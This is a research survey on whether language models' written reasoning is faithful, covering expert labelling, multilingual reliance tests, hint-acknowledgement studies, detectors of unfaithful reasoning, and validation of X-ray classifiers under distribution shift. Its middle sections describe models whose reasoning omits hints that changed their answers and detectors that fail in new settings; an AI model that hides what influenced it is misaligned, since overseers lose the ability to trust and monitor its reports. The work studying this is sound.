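The experts looked for eight visible signs. Some, such as arguing at length for one option and ignoring the others, suggest that the model chose its answer first and then justified it. Others are gaps in the logic. The most common sign was a skipped step, which appeared in 24% of cases.

Applying these signs takes a lot of judgement. One question asked what the word "coma" originally stood for. The model wrote that the word came from the Greek for deep sleep and therefore didn't stand for any phrase, which was the correct answer. The experts labelled the reasoning unfaithful because it overturned an earlier conclusion without explanation, but another reader could find it consistent.

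The labels again show that accuracy is a poor predictor of faithfulness. On algebra questions, Qwen was more accurate than Llama (88.6% compared with 75.3%), but the experts judged more of its reasoning unfaithful (26% compared with 22%). Across all chains, the correlation between a correct answer and faithful reasoning was 0.286.

Shen and colleagues also report that unfaithful reasoning becomes much more common under distribution shift. On biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions, 20.22% of reasoning chains were unfaithful "in-distribution" and 73.91% "out-of-distribution". The paper doesn't define either term or say how many chains were in each group. The smallest groups that would produce these percentages are 89 chains (18 unfaithful) and 23 chains (17 unfaithful). Even with groups this small, the difference is unlikely to be due to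 chance alone.

It is less clear that the shift was the cause. The developers of these four models haven't published their training data, so outsiders can't tell which biology questions resemble it. The "out-of-distribution" questions may simply have been harder. Within the logic questions, where the subject stayed the same, the share of unfaithful chains rose from 18% for easy questions to 38% for hard ones.

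More wrong answers could also explain part of the rise. In the published counts, the experts judged the reasoning unfaithful for 23% of right answers and 52% of wrong ones. If those rates applied to the biology questions, the share of unfaithful chains would reach only 52% even if every answer were wrong. The remaining 22 points would need another explanation, although biology questions may have different rates.

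### The same questions in eight languages

Resck and colleagues studied a shift in language alone, using 1,347 multiple-choice exam questions and professional translations of them. Half of the eight subjects, such as world religions and clinical knowledge, depend mainly on knowledge, and the other half, such as algebra and formal logic, depend mainly on reasoning. The researchers estimated how much text a model could have learned from in each language by counting tokens in a public collection of web pages, which had about 2.8 trillion tokens in English and about 43,000 in Yoruba, a West African language.

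They tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares the two extremes. The last row gives the share of answers to knowledge questions whose probability fell by more than about 1% after a one-word mistake in the reasoning.

| Measure | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with both reasoning and an answer | 97% | 35% |
| Accuracy of those outputs | 67% | 31% |
| Average probability of the model's own answer | 0.99 | 0.93 |
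| Knowledge answers affected by a mistake | 4% | 35% |

The models were much less accurate in Yoruba, where guessing would give 25% accuracy, but their answers depended on the written reasoning more often. In most of these cases, a mistake in the reasoning probably lowered the answer's probability without changing the answer. On questions about world religions, a mistake changed about 2% of answers in English and 10% in Yoruba.

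Resck and colleagues explain this with the *Reliance Hypothesis*. A model that can recall a fact can ignore a mistake in its reasoning. If it was trained on too little Yoruba text to recall the fact in that language, it has to follow the reasoning, including the mistake. It has to work out the answer to an algebra problem in any language, so the amount of training text in that language should matter less.

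The comparison between subjects mostly supports this. For each tenfold reduction in text, the average fall in log-probability after a one-word mistake grew by 0.16 on knowledge questions and hardly changed on reasoning questions. The observed average fall on knowledge questions was 1.2 larger in Yoruba than in English, so a typical mistake reduced the answer's probability by a further factor of about 3.3 in Yoruba.

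Individual questions show the same pattern. Among the knowledge questions that a model answered in both languages, the mistake changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times. For reasoning questions, the figures were 73 and 40.

Replacing the reasoning with dots or paraphrasing it also had a larger effect on knowledge questions in languages with less text. This trend wasn't clear for cutting the reasoning short, which had a smaller effect in those languages on reasoning questions.

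Another possible explanation is that the models were more confident in English, because the same mistake lowers the probability of a confident answer less. Suppose a mistake divides the odds of an answer by ten. An answer with a probability of 99.99% falls to 99.90%, which is too small a change to count in the table, while an answer at 95% falls to about 66%. The same mistake could therefore appear to have no effect in English even if the models used their reasoning just as much.

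But the results suggest that lower confidence isn't the main reason. Within any one language, a mistake didn't affect less confident answers more than confident ones. When the researchers adjusted for confidence, the trend on knowledge questions weakened only from 0.16 to 0.14 per tenfold reduction. Confidence also fell at nearly the same rate for both types of question, so it can't explain why the trend appears mainly in one of them.

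The small number of Yoruba outputs is a more serious weakness. Aya produced both reasoning and an answer for only 4% of the Yoruba questions, and Llama for only 13%. The results might have been different on the remaining questions. With only the other two models, Gemma and Qwen, the trend on knowledge questions shrank to 0.06. It was still statistically significant, but it no longer differed significantly from the trend on reasoning questions. The evidence that reliance rises in languages with less text is stronger than the evidence for the explanation of that rise.

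The mistakes also varied between languages. The second model was supposed to change one word, but did so in only 67% of cases in English and about half in Swahili and Bengali. Some of the other edits rewrote or shortened the reasoning, which could make the effect look larger. Counting only single-word edits reduced the trend on knowledge questions to 0.10.

Resck and colleagues also describe a study of mathematics problems in 11 languages by Zhao and colleagues (2026), which found that models relied on their reasoning more in other languages than in English. The Reliance Hypothesis doesn't predict this, since a model has to calculate the answer in English too. Larger models may also know more in Yoruba, and would then have less need to follow their reasoning in that language.

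### Visible signs and causal reliance

The biology result suggests that written reasoning becomes less faithful in a new setting, and the Yoruba result suggests the opposite. The difference in what the two studies measured explains this conflict better than the difference in models does. Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, so the models are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Suppose a model answering a question in Yoruba writes, "The festival takes place in spring. So the answer is C." If changing "spring" to "autumn" makes the model answer D, the answer depended on the reasoning, even though an expert would probably call the reasoning unfaithful because it skips the step from spring to C. In English, the same model might write a smooth and complete argument for a fact it already remembers. The expert would accept that argument, although changing it would not change the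 answer.

Both results could therefore be true of the same model. Reasoning in an unfamiliar setting may contain more gaps and still have more influence on the answer. To test this directly, researchers would need to apply both methods before and after the same shift, which neither study reports doing.

Shen and colleagues compared the two methods on their whole collection and found that they often disagree. On the biology questions, agreement (kappa) between the one-mistake test and the expert labels ranged from −0.15 to 0.28, depending on the model. On algebra, it reached 0.54 for Llama but only 0.11 for Qwen. The researchers suggest that the test works only when it changes a step that matters, which is more likely in a tight calculation than in a loose argument about facts. The disagreement could also mean the visible signs are a poor guide to what the model used.

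A language model that graded the reasoning agreed better with the experts, with a kappa of 0.30 to 0.59 on the logic questions. But its instructions described the types of unfaithfulness the experts were looking for, so the agreement shows only that a model can apply the experts' criteria, not that the criteria are correct.

### Influences missing from the reasoning

Even reasoning that determines the answer can be incomplete. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours a certain option. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it.

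In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

The models also acknowledged some types of hint more often than others. They acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to a user's opinion and 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency, so a good result with one type of hint may not carry over to another. The percentages also depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. In a separate study, Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

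These omissions also occur outside English. Resck and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Onyame and colleagues, in which models working in a range of languages almost never mentioned misleading hints. A model can omit a hint and still rely more on its written reasoning, because the hint can influence what the model writes without being mentioned. For someone supervising a model in Yoruba, the written reasoning might therefore show which steps led to the answer better than it shows why the model took them.

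Young also cites Meek and colleagues, who found that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor when its reasoning leaves out key factors. The reasoning of some model families was much easier to monitor than that of others.

### Giving one model's reasoning to another

One model's explanation can also be given to another model. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave five reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, reasoning that other models had written, after having another language model delete any statement of the answer. They then measured how often the five models agreed with one another.

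On 100 medical calculations, sharing the reasoning raised agreement among models from 25% to 66%. On a second task, in which the models had to infer an instruction from examples, agreement rose only from 54% to 62%. The difference may reflect the type of reasoning. If the reasoning for a medical calculation contains every step except the final result, any model that can do the last bit of arithmetic will reach the same answer.

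The models sometimes agreed on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B got 43% of the medical calculations right with its own reasoning but 24% with the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. That smaller model improved from 14% to 34% when given QwQ-32B's reasoning.

Further training with reinforcement learning on the medical task made reasoning more persuasive but not always better. When the five models used reasoning from one small DeepSeek model, this training raised their agreement from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%. With reasoning from a small Llama model, both agreement and accuracy rose.

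Pal and colleagues treat transfer as related to faithfulness but distinct from it. If a second model follows the reasoning to the same answer, the text contains enough information to lead a reader there. But the first model might have chosen its answer before writing the reasoning, and a good justification for a remembered answer would also transfer well. Transfer is therefore closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. In a survey, 15 researchers in computer science and health care tended to prefer the reasoning that produced more agreement between models, although the survey compared only four sources of reasoning.

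### Detectors in a new setting

A developer can't ask experts to read every chain of reasoning, so researchers have built automatic detectors of unfaithful reasoning. These detectors learn from examples, so like any other classifier, they can fail in a new setting. In the preprint *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) tested five existing types of detector and one of their own on new subjects, new models and a new language. The table gives the detectors' AUROC.

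| What the detector uses | Source setting | New subject | New model | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of a hint | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Responses to altered reasoning | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Activations | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Behaviour and activations | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Attention patterns | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| SIFT (changes in activations during reasoning) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

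The detector that performed best in the source setting lost the most performance in new ones. SIFT lost the least, partly because its training penalised rules that worked in only some settings, but its AUROC of 0.65 in a new language is still low. The language test covered only English and Turkish.

Mohammad and colleagues conclude that distribution shift isn't the main problem. They altered chains of thought in ways that shouldn't affect faithfulness, such as paraphrasing them, and counted how often a detector's verdict changed. They estimated that over 80% of these changes would occur anyway if they retrained the detector with a different random seed. But their results support this figure only for the detector based on attention patterns (82%). For the other five detectors, the share was about 30% or less, so most of their verdict changes came from the altered text.

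There are other reasons to treat the preprint with caution. SIFT gave no result for 51% of the chains. When the researchers made it classify 70% of them, it did no better than an average of several simpler detectors. The preprint also reports SIFT results for Claude 3 and GPT-4o, although the developers of those models don't give outsiders access to the activations SIFT needs.

Detectors that only observe how a model responds to tests have a more basic limit, which Mohammad and colleagues state as a theorem. If a model that uses its reasoning and one that doesn't would respond identically to every alteration the detector tries, the detector must give both the same score. More training data wouldn't help the detector tell them apart; it would need a different kind of alteration or access to the model's activations.

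Checking whether the answer is right can detect unfaithful reasoning better than a specialised detector. Angdembay and colleagues labelled reasoning as unfaithful whenever the answer was wrong and got an AUROC of 0.696 on the released *FaithCoT-Bench* data, better than any of the purpose-built signals they tested. (The counts in the original paper would give about 0.64.) But this method requires the correct answers, which a developer often doesn't have in a new setting. It also misses all unfaithful reasoning that leads to a right answer.

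## How reliability and faithfulness are tested in a new setting

The most direct way to test a model in a new setting is to collect cases there, establish the correct answers and count the errors. Medical researchers call this *external validation*. But a hospital considering an X-ray classifier may have confirmed diagnoses for only a few of its thousands of images, so researchers have also developed tests that don't need correct answers. Each of these tests works only if the new setting differs from the old one in a particular way. Tests of explanations often don't need correct answers either, but they need controls, because some methods produce convincing explanations of networks that have learned nothing.

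### Labelled cases from the new setting

A tester with labelled cases can calculate any measure of performance, and the choice of measure affects the conclusion. Rafferty and Rajan found that F1 scores fell much more than AUROC when chest X-ray networks moved to another collection. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that are flagged.) One network trained on NIH images detected only about one in 1,000 positive cases in MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston. The losses depended more on the pair of collections than on the network's design, so a good result at one new hospital is weak evidence of how a network will perform at another.

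An average can also hide poor performance on some patients. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2025) estimated each patient's prior probability of having a condition, meaning the probability before taking the X-ray into account. Models tended to do worse on patients with a higher prior probability. Performance also fell when the researchers matched or reweighted patients so that the prior probability no longer predicted the diagnosis.

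Such differences are hard to measure in small groups. The Stanford dataset that Chapagai and colleagues used had 720 X-rays, but only 10 showed a lung lesion. If a network caught 8 of those 10, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 44% to 97%.

### Benchmarks that hold out whole hospitals or regions

Developers can approximate external validation by holding out an entire hospital, region or time period from training. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets for this purpose with help from specialists in each field. The table shows how models trained with standard methods scored on five of them, in percentages.

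| Task | What changes | Comparison score | Score under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Wheat heads in photographs | Location and time | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Land use in satellite images, worst region | Year | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Toxic online comments, average and worst group | Demographic group mentioned | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Code completion | Code repository | 75.4 | 67.9 |

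Testers report results for the worst group because a high average can hide poor accuracy for that group. In the toxic-comment row, the model was right 92% of the time on average, but only 56% of the time for comments about one demographic group.

The comparison score also has to account for how difficult the new images are. A wheat model might do badly in North American fields because they look unlike the European fields in its training data, or because the wheat there grows more densely and is harder for any model to count. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included target images and tested both models on the same target fields. The second model scored 63.3 and the first 49.6, so most of the gap comes from the shift rather than from harder images. The tumour row lacks this control. Its two scores come from different hospitals' slides, so some of the 23-point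 gap could reflect more difficult slides.

Results on the tumour slides also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points at the new hospital, so a tester who trains and tests only one network could easily mistake a lucky run for a robust method. The special training methods discussed earlier helped on only one dataset, the toxic comments, where GroupDRO raised the worst group's score from 56.0 to 70.0. On the tumour slides, GroupDRO scored 68.4, IRM 64.2 and CORAL 59.5, all below ordinary training.

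WILDS can't show how often moving a model to a new setting hurts performance, because its developers chose datasets with large performance drops. They also describe several real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including one in sentiment classification across different Yelp users.

Later benchmarks widened the range of shifts. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes NICO++, a collection of 200,000 images whose developers measured covariate shift and concept shift and found that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of both. The paper also introduces MMDG-Bench, which tests models that combine several types of input, including cases where one type is missing. BOSS and GLUE-X are similar benchmarks for text. Researchers still use WILDS. For example, *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) follows its scoring rules for the worst region in satellite images.

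Standard benchmarks may not test how well large pretrained models handle new domains. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains in these benchmarks are not well separated for CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP does well on the benchmarks without further training, possibly because it has seen similar or identical images.

### Unfamiliar inputs, confidence and agreement

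A tester with no target labels can at least check whether the new inputs resemble the source inputs. *Unfamiliar-input detection* gives each input a score, such as the distance between its activations and those of typical source inputs. If the tester sets the cut-off so that 1% of source inputs exceed it, and 30% of a new hospital's inputs do, that hospital's inputs are clearly different. This method would probably have flagged the Mount Sinai emergency images that had black and white swapped.

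But unfamiliar inputs don't always cause errors, and a model can also fail on familiar ones. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a distinction from the OoDBench+ benchmark that helps explain failures on familiar inputs. In *diversity shift*, target inputs come from a region that the training data didn't cover. In *correlation shift*, the connection between a shortcut and the answer changes. The earlier example of models A and B is a correlation shift. Patients whose scanner mark and lung shadow point to different diagnoses make up 9.5% of the source setting and 50% of the target setting. No single image would look strange, so the tester would have to notice that this combination had become much more common.

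A second approach estimates the model's accuracy from its average confidence. This works well for model C, which used both features. Its average confidence in the target setting is about 75%, and its accuracy is 72.5%. For model A, which used only the scanner mark, average confidence stays at 95% while accuracy falls to 50%. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) explains that the estimate requires confidence scores that are calibrated in the target setting, and the tester is usually trying to find out whether they are.

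A tester can also estimate error from how often two models disagree. If two models disagree about whether a patient has pneumonia, exactly one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the share of patients on whom they disagree. Models A and B disagree on 50% of target patients, so their average error is at least 25%, and the true figure is 27.5%. The tester would know that something had gone wrong, but not that A was responsible for nearly all of the error. If both models had learned the scanner mark, they would agree on every patient and the tester would detect no errors.

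Decker and colleagues cite proofs that no method can estimate accuracy without labels under arbitrary shifts. For example, the same X-rays could come with either of two sets of diagnoses, and a method that uses only the X-rays has to give the same estimate for both, even if the model's accuracy differs between them.

### Sets of answers with a promised error rate

*Conformal prediction* has the model give a set of possible answers, rather than estimating its accuracy. The method guarantees that the set will contain the correct answer at least, say, 90% of the time.

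It needs n labelled patients whom the model didn't train on. For each of them, the tester calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The threshold q is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the permitted error rate. For a new patient, the set includes every answer with a score of at most q. If new patients come from the same distribution as the n labelled ones, the guarantee holds even for a poor model, although a poor model produces larger sets.

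Suppose a hospital has 100 labelled patients, 80 with clear images and 20 with blurry ones. The model is right for 95% of the clear images, with 95% confidence, and for 75% of the blurry images, with 75% confidence. At a second hospital, 20% of images are clear and 80% are blurry.

| Image and prediction | Score | Source patients | Weight | Weighted patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, right | 0.05 | 76 | 1/4 | 19 |
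| Blurry, right | 0.25 | 15 | 4 | 60 |
| Blurry, wrong | 0.75 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Clear, wrong | 0.95 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |

With α = 0.1, k is 91. The 91st smallest score is 0.25, so q is 0.25. This covers 91% of source patients but only 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 75% = 79% of patients at the second hospital, which is below the promised 90%.

*Reweighting* restores it. The tester gives each source patient the weight

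w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

which is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 for a clear image and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for a blurry one. A threshold of 0.25 now covers 79 of the 100 weighted patients, so the tester has to raise it to 0.75, which covers 99. (The full method also adds the new patient's own weight to the total, which doesn't change the threshold here.) The promise holds again, but at a price. For blurry images, both answers now score at most 0.75, so 80% of patients at the second hospital get a set that contains both "pneumonia" and "healthy".

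The method works because P(y|x) is the same at both hospitals. Multiplying P_source(x, y) by w(x) then gives P_target(x, y), so the weighted source patients represent target patients.

Now suppose the second hospital has the same mix of images as the first but defines pneumonia more strictly, so that the model is right for only 75% of clear images. P(x) hasn't changed, so every weight is 1 and q stays at 0.25. The sets contain the correct answer for 75% of patients instead of 90%. No weights based only on the images could correct this.

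Reweighting has practical limits even when only the inputs shift. The tester has to estimate the weights from samples. In the example, 20 patients carry 80% of the total weight, so a few unusual ones could move the threshold. If the second hospital has a type of image that the first never had, there are no source scores to reweight for that type.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes treating SHAP scores concentrated on a few features as a warning sign that a model's coverage may fail. With a cut-off of 40%, this sign correctly classified 11 of 12 tasks by whether coverage held up, and the one error was a false alarm. Twelve tasks are too few to establish a rule, and the sign can't distinguish between models A and B, which both rely entirely on one feature even though only A fails.

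Researchers can also plan for several settings from the start. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) uses WILDS data to test models that output sets of possible answers. It treats each of 43 patients in the tumour slides as a separate domain, and describes its results as a promising step.

### Repeating the removal test with controls

A researcher can test an explanation in a new setting by repeating the removal test on target inputs. This needs no labels, but the result is hard to interpret without a control, such as covering a random region of the same size. Suppose that covering the region marked by a heatmap lowers the probability of pneumonia by 0.30 at both the old and the new hospital, while covering a random region lowers it by 0.05 at the old hospital and by 0.28 at the new one, perhaps because any grey square on the new scanner's images disrupts the network's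 prediction. The marked region then matters much more than a random one at the old hospital (by 0.25) but hardly more at the new one (by 0.02). Without the control, the explanations would appear equally faithful at both hospitals.

Random removal doesn't solve the problem of redundant evidence, such as pneumonia that shows in both lungs.

### Floors and ceilings for probes

A probe's score can also fall for reasons unrelated to the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers on a statistical task in which the best possible score is known exactly. Each example contains several studies of the same effect. Study i reports a result xᵢ and its sampling variance σᵢ², which measures the noise from its limited sample. The true effect also varies between studies with variance τ², which the transformer isn't given. To combine the results well, the transformer should weight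 each study by 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so it has to infer τ² from how widely the results scatter.

Garg trained probes to read the logarithm of the total weight from the activations:

T = log Σᵢ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²)

The measure is R², the share of the variation in T that the probe predicts. It fell from 0.64 in the source setting to 0.40 in the target setting. Most of the scatter came from real differences between studies in the source setting, but from sampling noise in the target setting.

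This could mean that the transformer represents T less well in the target setting. It could also mean that the target data contain less information about T, so that no system could recover it as well. Garg separates the two with a pair of reference points. The *floor* is the best R² that anyone could get from the sampling variances alone, without inferring τ². The *ceiling* is the best R² from everything in the input. The distance between them is the *headroom*, and the corrected score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

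U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe recovered slightly more of the available information after the shift, so the fall in R² came from the data. When sampling noise dominates, T depends less on τ², which raises the floor, and the scatter carries less information about τ², which lowers the ceiling. Both effects reduced the headroom, but the lower ceiling accounts for most of the reduction.

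The transformer's predictions still got worse. In the source setting, its error was within 3% of the error of an ideal method that knows τ². In the target setting, its error was 2.1 to 2.6 times the ideal method's. Part of that gap may be unavoidable for any system that has to infer τ², but a tester who looked only at the corrected probe score would have missed a serious loss of reliability.

Garg also calculated floors for published probes of language models and of Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. For the language models, the floor is the score a simple classifier reaches using short strings of characters or words in the input. For Othello-GPT, it is the score reached by knowing which player placed each disc, without working out which discs later changed colour. The Othello rows and the last two rows of the table give accuracy.

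| What the probe reads | Floor | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| Location of New York places (R²) | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Othello board as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello board as mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Age, gender and other attributes of a user | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 |

The user-attribute probes show little about the model, because a classifier that only counts words does about as well on the same conversations. The evidence is strongest for the truth probes, because researchers tested them in a new setting. When Garg trained and tested the word-based classifier on number comparisons, it scored 0.97 to 0.99. When the classifier trained on those comparisons was tested on Spanish–English translations, it did no better than guessing, while the probe still worked, so the change of topic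 served as a control for wording.

The ceiling is exactly 1 for Othello, because the moves determine the board. Garg also sets it to 1 for the language-model probes, although nobody knows their true ceiling. When researchers have to estimate the reference points from samples, underestimating them makes the corrected score too high. The exact results in the first table come from transformers with fewer than a million parameters.

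### Comparison with a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found places in its brain where activity appeared to track the emotions in the photographs. They had run a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explanations has a similar problem. Heatmaps, probes and sparse autoencoders have all produced plausible results on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper's remedy is to run the same method on many random networks of the same design and ask how often the result is at least as good. With B random networks, the p-value is

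p = (1 + number of random networks that match or beat the trained one) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The researchers tried this with 100 random networks on three probing tasks. For BERT, an older language model from Google, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer. But the researchers couldn't distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer, which at the usual 5% threshold means that at least five of the 100 random networks did as well. For parts of speech, they could distinguish the trained network only at the middle layers.

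The third task was to predict the location of named places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model. Before any layer had processed the text, R² was already about 0.45. Random layers lowered it to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The final layers clearly beat the random ones, so training had added something, although much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. Garg's text-only floor for places around the world was 0.61, so a probe might beat a random network and still reveal no more than the names themselves do. (The two studies used different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.)

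Other controls are narrower. Randomising a single block of layers tests whether that block matters. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels. For attributions, the researcher can check whether the heatmap changes when the weights do, as Adebayo and colleagues did.

Passing such a test doesn't make an explanation correct. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a more basic problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. One source of this problem is the underspecification already described for models and probes, and another is redundancy. If either of two pathways in a network is enough to produce the answer, removal tests may support different accounts of how the network works. The paper recommends using more targeted interventions to distinguish between such accounts and reporting all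 the explanations that remain.

### Tracing a loss of performance to the inputs that changed

When a deployed model's performance changes, the people who run it want to know why and what to fix. One simple approach is to look for features that have shifted and are important to the model's predictions. This can mislead, because a model may be robust to changes in an important feature.

Decker and colleagues propose *Explanatory Performance Estimation* (XPE), which needs labelled source cases but only unlabelled target ones. It works in three steps:

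1. It matches target inputs with source inputs so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, a technique called optimal transport.
2. It assumes that each target input has the same correct answer as its partner, and uses that answer to estimate the model's error.
3. It changes some features of the target input back to the partner's values, recalculates the error for different combinations of features, and divides the change among the features in the same way as SHAP.

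Suppose a dirty scanner adds a mark and a smudge to a healthy patient's X-ray, and the network from the SHAP example treats the smudge as a lung shadow. Its predicted probability of pneumonia rises from 0.1 to 0.9. XPE would attribute 0.5 of this rise to the mark and 0.3 to the smudge, so an engineer would know to clean the scanner rather than retrain the network.

The researchers prove that if the shift changes the probabilities of the correct answers by at most ε, the estimated average error is off by at most 2ε (when the largest possible loss is 1). This approach suits dirty lenses and failing sensors, which alter the image but not the disease. At a hospital with a new definition of pneumonia, the copied answers would be wrong.

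To check XPE's attributions, Decker and colleagues added eight kinds of simulated damage to images, so they knew what each image looked like undamaged. They then restored groups of features and measured the correlation between the credit XPE gave those features and the actual recovery in performance. On chest X-rays, the correlation ranged from 0.25 for fog to 0.79 for impulse noise. Two simpler methods never exceeded 0.10.

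A second check adapts ROAR. The researchers removed the 5% of features to which XPE attributed the most performance loss, retrained the network, and measured how much of the loss remained. On pictures of clothing, 20% remained, but on chest X-rays, 96% did, so removal hardly helped. The simpler methods did even worse on X-rays, where removal at least doubled the loss. Removing a small part of an image may change so little because damage such as fog covers the whole image. Both checks rely on simulated damage, so they don't show how well XPE would explain performance loss in a real move between hospitals.

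Researchers can also explain the shift without reference to any model. Stein, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift*, look for a simple mapping M that turns source data P into something like target data Q. They score it by how much of the distance W between the two it removes:

PE = 1 − W²(M(P), Q) / W²(P, Q)

In one example, an existing method explained the difference between people with low and high incomes. It removed 87% of the squared distance between the groups overall but only 73.6% among women, partly because its mapping turned a mostly male group into a mostly female one. When Stein and colleagues optimised for the worst group, the reduction rose to 81.8% among women and fell only to 86.6% overall. Such an explanation may help a hospital understand how its patients differ from those in the training data, but it can't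 show whether the difference affects the classifier.

### Testing predictions and explanations on the same X-rays

Most studies test either the predictions or the explanations. Chapagai and colleagues tested both on the same 303,768 decisions from each of two networks, to find out whether a heatmap can help a doctor recognize that a particular prediction is wrong. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrates on the chest compared with the rest of the image, and used this measure to separate correct alarms from false ones. They compared it with a simple measure of confidence, the margin between the network's score and its cut-off. The table gives AUROCs for DenseNet-121, the better of the two networks.

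| Warning signal | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Heatmap's focus on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |

The heatmaps were useless as a warning at the first two sites. At Hanoi they carried some information, but adding them to a detector fitted at NIH lowered its AUROC by 0.023. Heatmaps that focused more on the chest went with slightly more false alarms at NIH but fewer at Hanoi. Keeping only the more confident half of the alarms at Hanoi cut the share of false ones from 57% to 42%.

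The heatmaps did pass a random-network control, since they changed completely when the researchers randomised the network's last layer. So a heatmap can depend on what the network has learned and still not reveal its errors. But how much a heatmap focuses on the chest measures whether it looks plausible, not whether it is faithful. A faithful heatmap of a false alarm may well mark the chest, because the network found its evidence there. The researchers would have had to add a removal test to judge faithfulness.

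The table compares the methods by what they require from the target setting.

| Method | Needs from the target setting | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| External validation | Labelled cases | Accuracy, calibration, worst group | Small groups; the next hospital |
| Held-out-domain benchmark | Nothing, but labelled data from other settings | Typical loss after a move | Shifts unlike those in the benchmark |
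| Unfamiliar-input detection | Inputs | Unusual cases | Changed shortcuts; new definitions |
| Average confidence | Inputs | Estimated accuracy | Confident errors |
| Agreement between models | Inputs | Minimum average error | Errors that the models share |
| Reweighted conformal prediction | Inputs | Sets with a promised error rate | Changes in P(y\|x) |
| Removal test with random removal | Inputs | Faithfulness of attributions | Redundant evidence |
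| Floor and ceiling | Inputs with the concept labelled | Corrected probe score | Whether the model uses the concept |
| Random-network control | Same data as the method tested | Effect of training on the result | Rival explanations |
| XPE | Inputs | Features behind a loss | Changes in P(y\|x) |
| Explanation of the shift | Inputs | How the data changed | Effect on the model |

A hospital could combine several of them in one test of an X-ray classifier:

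1. **Fix the design.** Before seeing any target labels, the testers freeze the network and the heatmap method, including its reference images. They write down the measures, the patient groups and the results that would rule out using the network.
2. **Check the unlabelled images.** They count unfamiliar images, compare the mix of scanners and wards with the source data, and measure how often networks from separate training runs disagree.
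3. **Label a random sample.** Several radiologists label it using the hospital's own definition of pneumonia. With 100 cases, a sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points. If only 1.2% of images show pneumonia, as at NIH, finding 100 cases takes about 8,300 images.
4. **Split the patients.** The testers use one half to choose new cut-offs and adjust the confidence scores, and keep the other half for the test. Using the same patients for both would make the results look too good.
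5. **Score the predictions.** They report AUROC, sensitivity, false alarms and calibration error, overall and for the worst group.
6. **Score the heatmaps on the same images.** For each image, they cover the marked region and then 19 random regions of the same size. A heatmap passes if covering its region changes the output more than covering any of the others. A heatmap that marked a random region would pass one time in 20. They run the same test on source images, and check that randomising the weights changes the heatmaps.
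7. **Combine the two results.** They sort the images by whether the prediction was right and whether the heatmap passed, and compare the four shares with those from the source hospital. Radiologists then look at the heatmaps that passed, to see whether they mark lungs or scanner marks.

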